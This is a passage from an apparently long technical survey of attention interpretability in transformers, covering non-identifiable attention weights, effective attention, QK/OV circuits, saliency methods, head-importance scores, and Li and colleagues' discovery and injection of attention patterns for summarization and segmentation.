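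The smallest case has three positions whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Then n − d − 1 = 1, and the one free direction is (1, −2, 1). The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The later layers receive the same number whether the heatmap highlights the middle position or the two outer ones.

The formula counts free directions but doesn't measure how far the weights can move along them. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the other weights are close to zero and have little room to fall. Sharply focused heads may therefore have few alternative weight patterns that look very different. With 65 tokens or fewer, the formula doesn't guarantee any free directions.

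Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof does not account for where weights come from. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, which in their model also had 64 entries, and this limits the tables of scores it can produce (their rank cannot exceed 64). They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each that met the three conditions above. No head of that size could have produced any of them.

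This is a good objection, but they generated the alternatives at random, and a random table almost always has a high rank, so the test could easily miss rarer alternatives that a head could produce. They concluded that weights are closer to unique than the original proof implied, but still not reliably unique.

To fix this, they lengthened the value vectors from 64 entries to 512 and added the heads' outputs together, which kept the weights unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 0.803 to 0.877, but the classifier had only one layer, and the change also gave it more parameters.

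Another remedy corrects the weights without changing the model. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of a that doesn't affect aT, and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-position example, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first position gets a weight of zero because its value is zero. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for short texts and diverged from them as texts grew longer. Effective attention also lacked the raw weights' peak on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based analysis.

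Effective attention doesn't have to sum to 1 and can include negative numbers, so it is harder to read as shares. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose a version that does sum to 1. Their version can still include negative numbers, although they claim it never does. In the three-position example, it turns the weights (0.01, 0.08, 0.91) into roughly (−0.12, 0.33, 0.78).

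Anyone with access to the model can still read the actual weights, but part of what a heatmap shows may have no effect on what the model does next.

### When a position no longer stands for its word

Attention heatmaps label their rows and columns with words, but after the first layer a head attends to hidden states that already mix several words. Brunner and colleagues estimated this mixing in BERT by measuring how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input word. The word at a hidden state's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth.

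The labels still have some meaning. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. In the last two layers, the position's own word was still the largest single contributor 70% of the time, and a simple learned mapping recovered the correct word from 93% of the final hidden states. But even when the original word is easy to recover, a head can attend to a hidden state because of something else it contains.

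*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traced an attention pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that the words alone don't explain. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the hidden state at "a". The later head, which tends to link places that don't belong together, was responding to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia.

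The researchers tested this by changing the country. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Across the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention was 0.27. Ivory Coast was evidently an unusually strong case, but the difference was in the expected direction.

### Around and after the heads

Attention heads add to a hidden state without replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things:

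z = x + (combined output of the heads)

new hidden state = z + F(z)

Here x is the old hidden state and F is the feed-forward network. The residual connection carries x forward unchanged, so a position retains information about its own word even if every head gives that position a weight of zero. It also means that a head's weights, which always sum to 1, don't show how much the head changed the hidden state. If the old state has length 10 and the head adds a vector of length 0.1, that vector is only 1% as long as the old state, even if one of the head's weights is 0.9.

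The feed-forward network then transforms the result in ways that separate word scores cannot capture. Suppose one of its units outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. If two heads each supply 0.6, the unit outputs 0.2, but if either head supplies nothing, it outputs zero. Neither head's heatmap would show that the effect required both heads.

### Scoring the input words directly

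Norm-based analysis and effective attention both correct the weights within a single layer. Attention flow, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, combines the weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input word contributes. Bibal and colleagues describe a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors, and that raw attention weights are not. This supports using attention flow, but these Shapley values divide credit for the flow of attention, so they still omit the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

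Bastings and Filippova argue that people who want to know which words mattered should use input saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose, instead of trying to repair attention weights. They reason that these methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, including the value vectors, the mixing, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks, while attention weights come from one point in it.

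The main methods work as follows:

- **Gradient × input** multiplies the output's sensitivity to a word's vector by the vector itself. If the output is 5x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, it is more sensitive to x₁ (5 against 1), but x₂ contributes more (2 against 0.5).
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. This helps when a model is already so confident that small changes barely affect its output.
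- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer.
- **Occlusion** is close to the leave-one-out measure that Jain and Wallace used, but it blanks out each word instead of deleting it. It takes n + 1 runs for n words.

Gradients, like attention weights, are easy to obtain. They require one extra backward pass through the model and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova note that researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, and ask why those researchers don't use gradients directly. Even in translation, where attention heatmaps first became popular, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words across languages better than attention did.

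Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have problems. Blanking out a word may change the output simply because the resulting input is unusual, and some saliency methods give unreliable results. A list of word scores also explains a prediction only in a narrow sense. They don't endorse any particular method, and they consider the role of attention within a model worth studying.

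Their argument is hard to rebut when applied to the responsibility claim, that heavily weighted words decided the output. It matters less for the description and dependence claims, because a score for each input word does not show which head moved the information or how.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

Researchers call a head's query and key matrices its QK circuit, and its value and output matrices its OV circuit. As *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* summarises it, the QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what information it passes forward. An attention heatmap shows the result of the QK circuit but nothing about the OV circuit.

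Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" earlier in a poem. Its QK circuit matches an "ee" sound at the end of one line with a line break after an "ee" sound, so the rhyme determines where the head attends. Its OV circuit just copies the line break, which raises the probability that the model will start a new line. A heatmap of the attention weights shows the link between "gleam" and the line break, but not the rhyme or the copying.

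Two heads can also attend to the same word and use it in opposite ways. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the same model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, heads attended from the colour to "banana", but the OV circuits of these heads mostly signalled a plausible statement for yellow and a false one for red. A heatmap averaged over all heads could look much the same for both questions, although the model answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second.

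### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

If attention weights show only where a head reads, a fuller explanation should also cover what information the head moves and why it reads there. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic addressed what information is moved. They trained a substitute for a model's feed-forward networks, built from features, units that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a name or a kind of question. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

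They held the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run so that these contributions would be simple sums. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it. They acknowledge that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

One such prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. When the model chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct.

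Kamath and colleagues filled in much of this gap four months later. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the hidden states at two positions. If each hidden state is a sum of features, the score can be multiplied out:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (strength of feature i at the attending position) × (strength of feature j at the attended position) × (how well the head's QK circuit matches i with j)

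A few other terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms indicate why the score was high. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph. The attention weight is only one factor in that calculation, along with the strengths of the two features and how well the OV circuit turns one into the other.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads' attention scores depended partly on whether a token was a name and partly on whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from only the calculation of these scores, the model gave generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". In the banana example, replacing yellow with red in the heads' queries moved their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". These interventions are much stronger evidence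 than a heatmap because the researchers changed the proposed reason for the attention and measured the effect on both the weights and the output.

Other groups are also studying why a head attends to particular tokens. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. A high attention score arises when a query and a key align within these components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that uses a single run of the model to identify the signals that cause a head to attend to a pair of tokens.

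Kamath and colleagues' explanations still have gaps. They break down individual attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions, and the researchers have no automatic way to find out why those positions scored lower. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the right option because it carried a "correct answer" feature, but the researchers could only partly trace how the model had computed that feature.

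They also had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to change its behaviour. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, later heads compensate by attending to it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. If altering one head's attention weights doesn't change the output, that is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using that head.

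## How do people discover task-specific attention patterns in a trained model?

To describe what an attention head does, a researcher first has to find a regularity in its weights. For a 512-token document, BERT-base computes 512 × 512 weights in each of its 144 heads, or nearly 38 million in all. In *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) narrow the search by combining automatic measurement with human inspection. A program ranks the heads by how much the model's loss depends on them. A person looks at the weights of the top-ranked heads and writes down any pattern as a yes-or-no rule. Another program then measures how closely every head follows that rule across a large set of texts.

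They tried this on two fine-tuned BERT models. BERTSum does extractive summarization, picking out the most representative sentences of a news article. Cross-Segment BERT does topic segmentation. It reads up to 128 tokens on each side of a possible boundary in a Wikipedia article and classifies whether the topic changes there.

### Estimating which heads matter

The direct way to measure a head's importance is to disable it and see how much the loss changes, but this takes a separate run for every head. Gradients give an estimate for all of them at once. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 when the head is disabled. If the loss changed at a constant rate between those two settings, disabling the head would change it by −∂L/∂ξ. Their importance score is the average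 size of that slope:

importance of head h = average over texts of | (output of h) · ∂L/∂(output of h) |

The dot stands for the dot product. Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) and the gradients for those entries are (−0.3, −0.1). The slope is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so disabling the head should raise the loss by about 0.5. On another text the slope might be +0.5. Without the absolute value, the two slopes would cancel out and the head would look useless. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason.

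Scoring every head takes only one forward and one backward pass over the data. This makes the method practical even for very large models, and *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applies it to one with 66 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues adapted a closely related score from *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019). Pruning means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller. The score multiplies each parameter by its gradient. To score a larger unit, one can either square the sum of these products or sum their squares. Molchanov and colleagues warn that the squared sum tracks true importance very poorly when the unit has many parameters, because gradients average out towards zero by the end of training. A BERT head has well over 100,000 parameters. Li and colleagues say they sum over all of a head's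 parameters, which could describe either version.

Both scores rate heads one at a time, so they can miss redundancy. Michel and colleagues disabled each of 96 encoder heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only 8 of these removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. The ranking is still useful, because they could remove 40% of BERT's heads, starting with the lowest-scoring, with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

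An importance score also doesn't measure a head's attention pattern. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that a head with sharply focused attention and one that spreads its attention widely can score about the same if their outputs are comparable. A high score is a good reason to inspect a head, but it isn't evidence that the head's attention pattern makes it important.

### Inspecting five examples

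Li and colleagues inspected the three highest-scoring heads in each layer, 36 of the model's 144 in total. Choosing by layer spreads the search across the model's full depth. But it still includes three heads from a layer where none matters much, and it leaves out two from a layer with five important heads.

The researchers used *T3-Vis* (2021), an interactive tool that several of them had built earlier. It displays a model's hidden states and attention weights and calculates the importance of its components. For each task, they drew five validation examples at random and looked at the weights for fewer than half of the tokens in each, which took less than an hour per task. For news summarization, the five examples came from a validation set of 13,368 articles.

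Researchers looked for patterns that help with the task and occur consistently among the relevant tokens. They could see only the consistency in a visualization, so at this stage they used the head's importance score as a proxy for how much a pattern helps.

They count a pattern as interpretable if and only if someone can write it as a predicate, a yes-or-no rule on a pair of tokens. Examples are "the attended token comes immediately before the attending one" and "both tokens are the same word". A program can check such a rule, but the definition excludes graded patterns, such as attention that fades with distance. An arbitrary list of token pairs also meets the definition, so a person still has to decide whether a pattern is meaningful.

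### Global relevance

To check that a pattern isn't peculiar to the five examples, Li and colleagues compute its global relevance for each head over the entire validation set:

GR(P, h) = average over texts of (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · [P(i, j)]

n is the number of tokens in the text, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j in head h. The bracket is 1 if the predicate P holds for the pair (i, j) and 0 otherwise. Since the weights from each position sum to 1, global relevance is the share of the head's attention that goes to pairs satisfying the predicate.

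Take a head's weights for the four-word text "cats chase cats daily", with one row for each attending word:

| | cats (1st) | chase | cats (2nd) | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats (1st) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| chase | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cats (2nd) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| daily | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

For "matching token", Li and colleagues count only words that occur at least twice, and they include a word's attention to itself. The relevant weights are 0.2 and 0.6 in the first row and 0.6 and 0.1 in the third. They add up to 1.5, so the global relevance is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. For "preceding token", the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. They add up to 1.4, so the global relevance is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35.

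The head's scores for matching and preceding tokens have different baselines. A head that gave every word a weight of 0.25 would score 0.25 for matching tokens and 0.1875 for preceding tokens. This head's raw score is slightly higher for matching, but its score relative to the baseline is higher for preceding, at almost 1.9 times the baseline compared with 1.5 times for matching. The maximum scores also differ. No head could score above 0.5 for matching here, because only two of the four words have a match.

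In real documents the baselines are much further apart. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 512 tokens, in sentences of 25 tokens each. Its global relevance is 25/512, or about 0.05, for "same sentence" and about 1/512, or 0.002, for "preceding token". A score of 0.05 would be about the baseline for "same sentence" but about 25 times the baseline for "preceding token".

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing heads only on the same predicate. They keep a pattern if at least one head scores more than three standard deviations above the average of all the heads. This is a reasonable but not very strict check against patterns that appear by chance. If the 144 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, at least one would pass about 18% of the time.

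The rule can also reject a pattern because too many heads share it, so it is better suited to finding unusual heads than widespread patterns. Suppose 15 heads put all their attention on pairs that satisfy a predicate and the other 129 put none there. The mean is 0.104 and the standard deviation is 0.305, so even those 15 heads are only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

### The patterns they kept and the heads they set aside

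Three kinds of pattern passed in both tasks.

| Pattern | When the predicate holds | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Matching token | Both tokens are the same, and the token occurs at least twice | Several heads, which ranked as more important for summarization than for segmentation |
| Same sentence or context | Both tokens are in the same sentence (summarization) or on the same side of the possible boundary (segmentation) | Mostly the middle and upper layers |
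| Preceding or following token | The attended token is immediately before or immediately after | The lower layers |

In one article, for example, the token "photo" attended mostly to other occurrences of "photo". This makes sense for a summarizer, since repeated words often indicate what an article is about. Li and colleagues later injected the patterns into other models, which improved their performance.

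The patterns may not be specific to these tasks. The same three appeared in both, in over 50% of the important heads. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that important patterns generalise, but both models started from the same pretrained BERT, so the patterns may come from pretraining. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned BERTSum from three random seeds and found that the attention weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.01, on a scale that runs to 0.69. This suggests that retraining BERTSum produces similar heatmaps, unlike retraining some of the recurrent networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested. But the divergence would also be low if fine-tuning hardly changed BERT's attention. Measuring global relevance in BERT before fine-tuning would show how much each task had added.

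Li and colleagues set aside two groups of heads, one of which attended to punctuation or to BERT's special tokens, such as the separator. These heads generally ranked outside the top three in their layer, which fits the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for separators. Still, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that the heads that best survived pruning attended to such tokens considerably more than BERT's heads in general.

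An attention head can look inactive on most tokens and still be useful on a few. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) describes a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator token. Someone who inspected half the tokens of five documents could easily classify it as a head that attends to separators.

The other group of important heads is more of a problem for explanation because nobody could interpret their patterns. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may work with other heads to perform complex linguistic operations, and they leave them for future work. Their three patterns therefore describe only the interpretable part of what the important heads do, and the rest may matter just as much to the model's output.

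### The catalogues of 2019

By 2022, people had been cataloguing attention heads for several years. In 2019 alone, three groups published lists of head functions, each using a different standard for deciding what a head does.

Clark and colleagues compared the word each BERT head attends to most with the correct answer from a grammatically annotated corpus. As a baseline, they used fixed-offset rules, such as "always pick the word two places to the left". One head matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best fixed offset. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% for a fixed offset. No single head did well on grammar overall.

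This measure favours specialised heads more than global relevance does. Clark and colleagues score a head only on words that have the relevant relation, and they ignore attention to special tokens. Global relevance divides by all the tokens in the text, so if 5% of tokens are direct objects, even a perfect direct-object head scores at most 0.05. Li and colleagues' three-standard-deviation rule partly makes up for this, because the other heads will usually score even lower.

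In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used numerical thresholds to classify attention heads in translation models. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice meant the preceding or following token. They called a head syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation at least 10% better than the best guess based on position. They also found that one first-layer head in each model pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

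They then trained the models further with a penalty on the number of active heads. With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads, the English-to-Russian model scored within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The positional and syntactic heads were removed last. This is better evidence that the model depends on those heads than an importance score would be, although the remaining heads could adjust during the extra training.

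In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention maps by their visual appearance. They labelled about 400 maps by hand as vertical stripes (attention to special tokens), diagonals (attention to neighbouring tokens), a mix of the two, blocks (attention within one sentence) or "heterogeneous" (everything else). They then trained an image classifier on these labels, which reached an F1 of 0.86, and used it to label many more maps. Between 32% and 61% of these were heterogeneous, depending on the task. They treat the heterogeneous share as an upper limit on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

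*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* reports a correlation of 0.015, practically zero, between a head surviving pruning and having a heterogeneous attention map. Researchers had suspected that heterogeneous maps were the most likely to reflect linguistic knowledge, in which case one might expect important heads to have them.

The shapes also depend on what is plotted. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeats the classification after subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output. Vertical stripes become less common, and blocks and diagonals become more common. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) plots, rather than the weights, how much each input word contributes to each position. The stripes and diagonals fade, while the blocks stay visible in the first few layers. A predicate such as "preceding token" may therefore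 describe a head's weights accurately but give a rather poor account of which words its output depends on.

Two of the three patterns that Li and colleagues found closely resemble entries in these lists. Neighbouring-token heads appear in all three lists, and "same sentence" is much like Kovaleva and colleagues' "block" pattern. The third, "matching token", is less like anything listed, though Clark and colleagues describe a head that links mentions of the same person or thing, which often share a word.

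### Searching by eye and searching automatically

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a program could test a ready-made list of patterns without anyone looking at a heatmap. They argue, reasonably, that a person can find patterns nobody would have thought to list, because the number of possible patterns is infinite. But their results closely resemble the earlier lists, which suggests that people also tend to see patterns they can already name.

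A person may also stop at the first rule that fits. In the "cats" example, the rule "preceding token" accounts for 35% of the head's attention, while "the attended word is a noun" accounts for 75%. Global relevance can confirm a proposed rule, but it can't show that a better one exists. Li and colleagues did not measure how many patterns their inspection missed, which they say would require extensive user studies.

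In a later paper, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) label heads without running the model on any text. They combine a head's value and output matrices with the model's vocabulary to estimate, for every pair of tokens, how strongly attending to one promotes the other. If "France" promotes "Paris", "Egypt" promotes "Cairo" and so on, the head maps countries to capitals. In GPT-2 small, they found all the name-copying heads that researchers had previously identified by hand, along with 25 more that perform similar operations, which suggests how much people can miss when they search by hand.

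Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the labelled heads matter to the model's behaviour. Disabling the country-to-capital heads in Pythia 12B, an open language model, cut its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while disabling randomly chosen heads left it at 95%. They then gave GPT-4o the strongest token pairs for each head in two other models, and it described a pattern for 62% of the heads. In a human check, 80% of its judgements about whether a pattern was present were correct. But the method covers only what a head passes on, and only operations that pairs of tokens can express, so it would miss the preceding-token pattern, which a person can recognise in seconds.

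Other automatic methods analyse attention maps directly. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained an image model on 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. For each head, they then grouped about 110,000 maps by similarity. Some groups matched known patterns, and others had nested squares that the researchers believe nobody had documented.

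As a control, Katzy and colleagues ran the models on random tokens, a check that would also be useful when inspecting patterns by eye. A few recognisable structures still appeared, but the squares did not, which suggests that the squares depend on meaningful input. A classifier given only the groups could predict whether the model's next piece of code was correct, with an accuracy of 55% to 70% depending on the task. Katzy and colleagues stress that their method identifies patterns but does not explain them, so someone still has to work out what a square means.

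Labels can also come from a head's outputs, as in *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), or take the form of short programs that imitate its attention. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) found these programs harder to write for BERT than for decoders. *Cognitive Mirrors* allows one head to have several functions and one function to involve several heads. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) gives good reason to allow several functions per head. It sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, excluding attention sinks, into twelve operations and finds that almost every head mixes them. In the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the attention. If BERT's heads are similarly mixed, then "matching-token head" describes only the most noticeable thing a head does, and a head forced to follow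 that pattern everywhere is quite different from the original head.

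## What happened when discovered patterns were injected into attention heads?

Li and colleagues then forced attention heads to follow the patterns they had found, and most of the models trained this way outperformed otherwise identical ones. They injected the patterns into small transformers trained from scratch and into extra heads added to a pretrained BERT. *Human Interpretation and Exploitation of Self-attention Patterns in Transformers* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) had already reported part of the summarization work and some results that help to interpret the later ones. All of these models are encoders of roughly BERT-base's size or smaller, so the findings may not carry over to today's much larger decoders.

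### Fixing and masking

A masked head computes its own attention weights but can use only the permitted positions:

masked head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

M has one entry for each pair of positions, which is 0 if the pattern allows the pair and minus infinity if it doesn't. The softmax then divides the full weight among the allowed positions and gives the others zero, as when a decoder blocks later tokens. The head still learns its queries and keys, so training determines how it divides its attention among the allowed positions.

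A fixed head doesn't compute scores at all:

fixed head = F V

F is a table of attention weights that the researchers set in advance. For the "preceding token" pattern, each row has a 1 in the column for the previous position and zeros elsewhere, so each position receives the value vector of the one before it. Masked and fixed heads both learn their value vectors, so training still determines what information they move.

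Li and colleagues print a slightly different formula for fixing, which applies a softmax to F first. Taken literally, this would make the head average almost evenly over the whole text instead of following the pattern. In a row of 512 entries with a single 1, the softmax gives the chosen token e / (e + 511), or about 0.5% of the weight, and each of the others about 0.2%. But they also write that each row has a single non-zero entry and that fixing has the same effect as masking, so they evidently intended the chosen token to have a weight of 1.

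They masked heads for the matching-token and same-sentence patterns, and they fixed heads for the two positional patterns. The table shows each pattern for the text "Cats sleep. Cats hunt.", without the full stops. Each group of four digits covers the four words in order, with 1 for a permitted position and 0 for a forbidden one.

| Attending word | Matching token | Same sentence | Preceding token | Following token |
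|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats (1st) | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| sleep | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| cats (2nd) | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
| hunt | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

Suppose an unconstrained head gives the first "cats" the weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. With the same scores, the matching-token mask changes these to 0.75, 0, 0.25 and 0, and the same-sentence mask to 0.43, 0.57, 0 and 0. Fixing the head to the following token gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, regardless of the scores.

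The matching-token mask restricts only repeated words, which can attend to themselves and to their other occurrences. A word that occurs only once, such as "sleep", can attend anywhere. The same-sentence mask is much looser in topic segmentation, where it only separates the text before a possible boundary from the text after it. If the two sides are equally long, it permits about half of all token pairs.

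### Six-layer models trained with the patterns

In the first set of experiments, Li and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 8 or 12 heads per layer. They gave each of the four patterns its own head in every layer, or two or three heads in some models. They did not search for the best layers or heads. A third group of models also had 12 heads but started with BERT's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

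Each task had two datasets. CNN/DM consists of news articles with bullet-point highlights, and NYT-50 consists of *New York Times* articles with summaries of at least 50 words. WikiSection and Wiki-727K contain Wikipedia articles, which the models had to divide by topic.

The summarization scores are ROUGE scores, which measure how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Like F1, each score combines precision and recall, and it ranges from 0 to 100. If a 50-word summary shares 20 words with a 40-word reference, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its ROUGE-1 is 44.4.

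The table gives ROUGE-1 for the two summarization datasets and F1 for the two segmentation datasets.

| Model | Heads with patterns | CNN/DM | NYT-50 | WikiSection | Wiki-727K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 0 | 40.50 | 45.86 | 0.671 | 0.353 |
| | 4 | 41.42 | 47.11 | 0.727 | 0.421 |
| | 8 | 41.37 | 47.17 | 0.714 | 0.395 |
| 12 heads | 0 | 40.53 | 46.07 | 0.681 | 0.372 |
| | 4 | 41.58 | 46.84 | 0.734 | 0.453 |
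| | 8 | 41.66 | 47.15 | 0.730 | 0.450 |
| | 12 | 41.68 | 47.17 | 0.728 | 0.430 |
| 12 heads, BERT embeddings | 0 | 40.74 | 46.07 | 0.704 | 0.511 |
| | 4 | 41.49 | 47.02 | 0.747 | 0.520 |
| | 8 | 41.57 | 47.16 | 0.748 | 0.515 |
| | 12 | 41.61 | 47.17 | 0.745 | 0.473 |

Injecting patterns into 4 of 8 heads raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DM from 40.50 to 41.42 and F1 on WikiSection from 0.671 to 0.727. These gains are too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs, since the standard deviation across random seeds was 0.03 for ROUGE and 0.002 for F1.

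Constraining more heads made little further difference to summarization and slightly worsened segmentation. When every head has a pattern, only the matching-token heads can attend freely, and only when they process a word that occurs once. Models with a pattern in every head still beat the unconstrained ones in almost every case, which suggests that the unconstrained models had not learned to use free attention well.

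Li and colleagues write that even the models with patterns in every head significantly outperform the plain transformer in all settings, but their results contain an exception. On Wiki-727K, the score of the model with BERT embeddings fell from 0.511 to 0.473 when all 12 heads had patterns. Its precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 0.415 to 0.367, so it missed more of the real boundaries. BERT's embeddings had helped the plain model most on this dataset. The constraint may have prevented the model from using some of the information in the embeddings, although it did not cause similar harm on WikiSection.

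### How large the gains are

The plain models were weak. Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, compared their BERTSum model with a trivial method that takes the first three sentences of every article. That method scores 40.42 on CNN/DM, and the plain eight-head model scored only 40.50. They also trained a small transformer without pretraining and found that it mostly chose sentences near the start of an article. The patterns may therefore have helped models that had learned little more than to prefer early sentences.

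ROUGE is also a rough guide to quality when differences are this small. Liu and Lapata asked people to answer questions about 20 CNN/DM articles after reading only a summary of each. Their small transformer's summaries scored 37.8 and the first three sentences of each article scored 42.5, although the transformer's ROUGE-1 was about half a point higher. Li and colleagues used only automatic scores, so it's unclear whether a reader would notice the improvement of 0.92.

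For segmentation, the best six-layer model with injected patterns reached an F1 of 0.520 on Wiki-727K, compared with 0.577 for an earlier recurrent network and 0.660 for the full Cross-Segment BERT. Lukasik, Dadachev and colleagues (2020) built the full model from the 24-layer version of BERT in *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention*. The six-layer models had similar precision to the full model but found far fewer of the boundaries. Injection helped mostly by raising recall, the share of boundaries found. With patterns in 4 of 12 heads, for example, recall rose from 0.255 to 0.350, while precision fell from 0.687 to 0.643.

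Li and colleagues also describe the summarization gains as an average improvement of 15%, which sounds much larger than a rise from 40.50 to 41.42. The raw score rose by only 2.3%. The 15% figure makes sense as the share of the remaining gap that the patterns closed, where the upper limit is an oracle, a program that picks sentences after seeing the reference summary. On CNN/DM the oracle's ROUGE-1 is 52.59, so the calculation is:

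share of gap closed = (41.42 − 40.50) / (52.59 − 40.50) = 0.92 / 12.09 = 7.6%

Averaging the same calculation over ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L gives about 7% for CNN/DM and 23% for NYT-50, which average 15%.

The NYT-50 half of that average is unreliable. Liu and Lapata computed its oracle score on 3,452 articles, measuring only recall and cutting each summary to the length of its reference. Li and colleagues used a test set of 17,223 articles and a score that also counts precision. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't give a meaningful gap. The 7% for CNN/DM is a safer estimate.

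### Testing the patterns separately

Li and colleagues injected the patterns into the eight-head model in every combination to find out which ones mattered. They evaluated the summaries with and without trigram blocking, a common way to avoid repetition. A summarizer normally picks the sentences in an article that the model scores highest. With trigram blocking, it skips any sentence that shares a three-word sequence with one it has already chosen.

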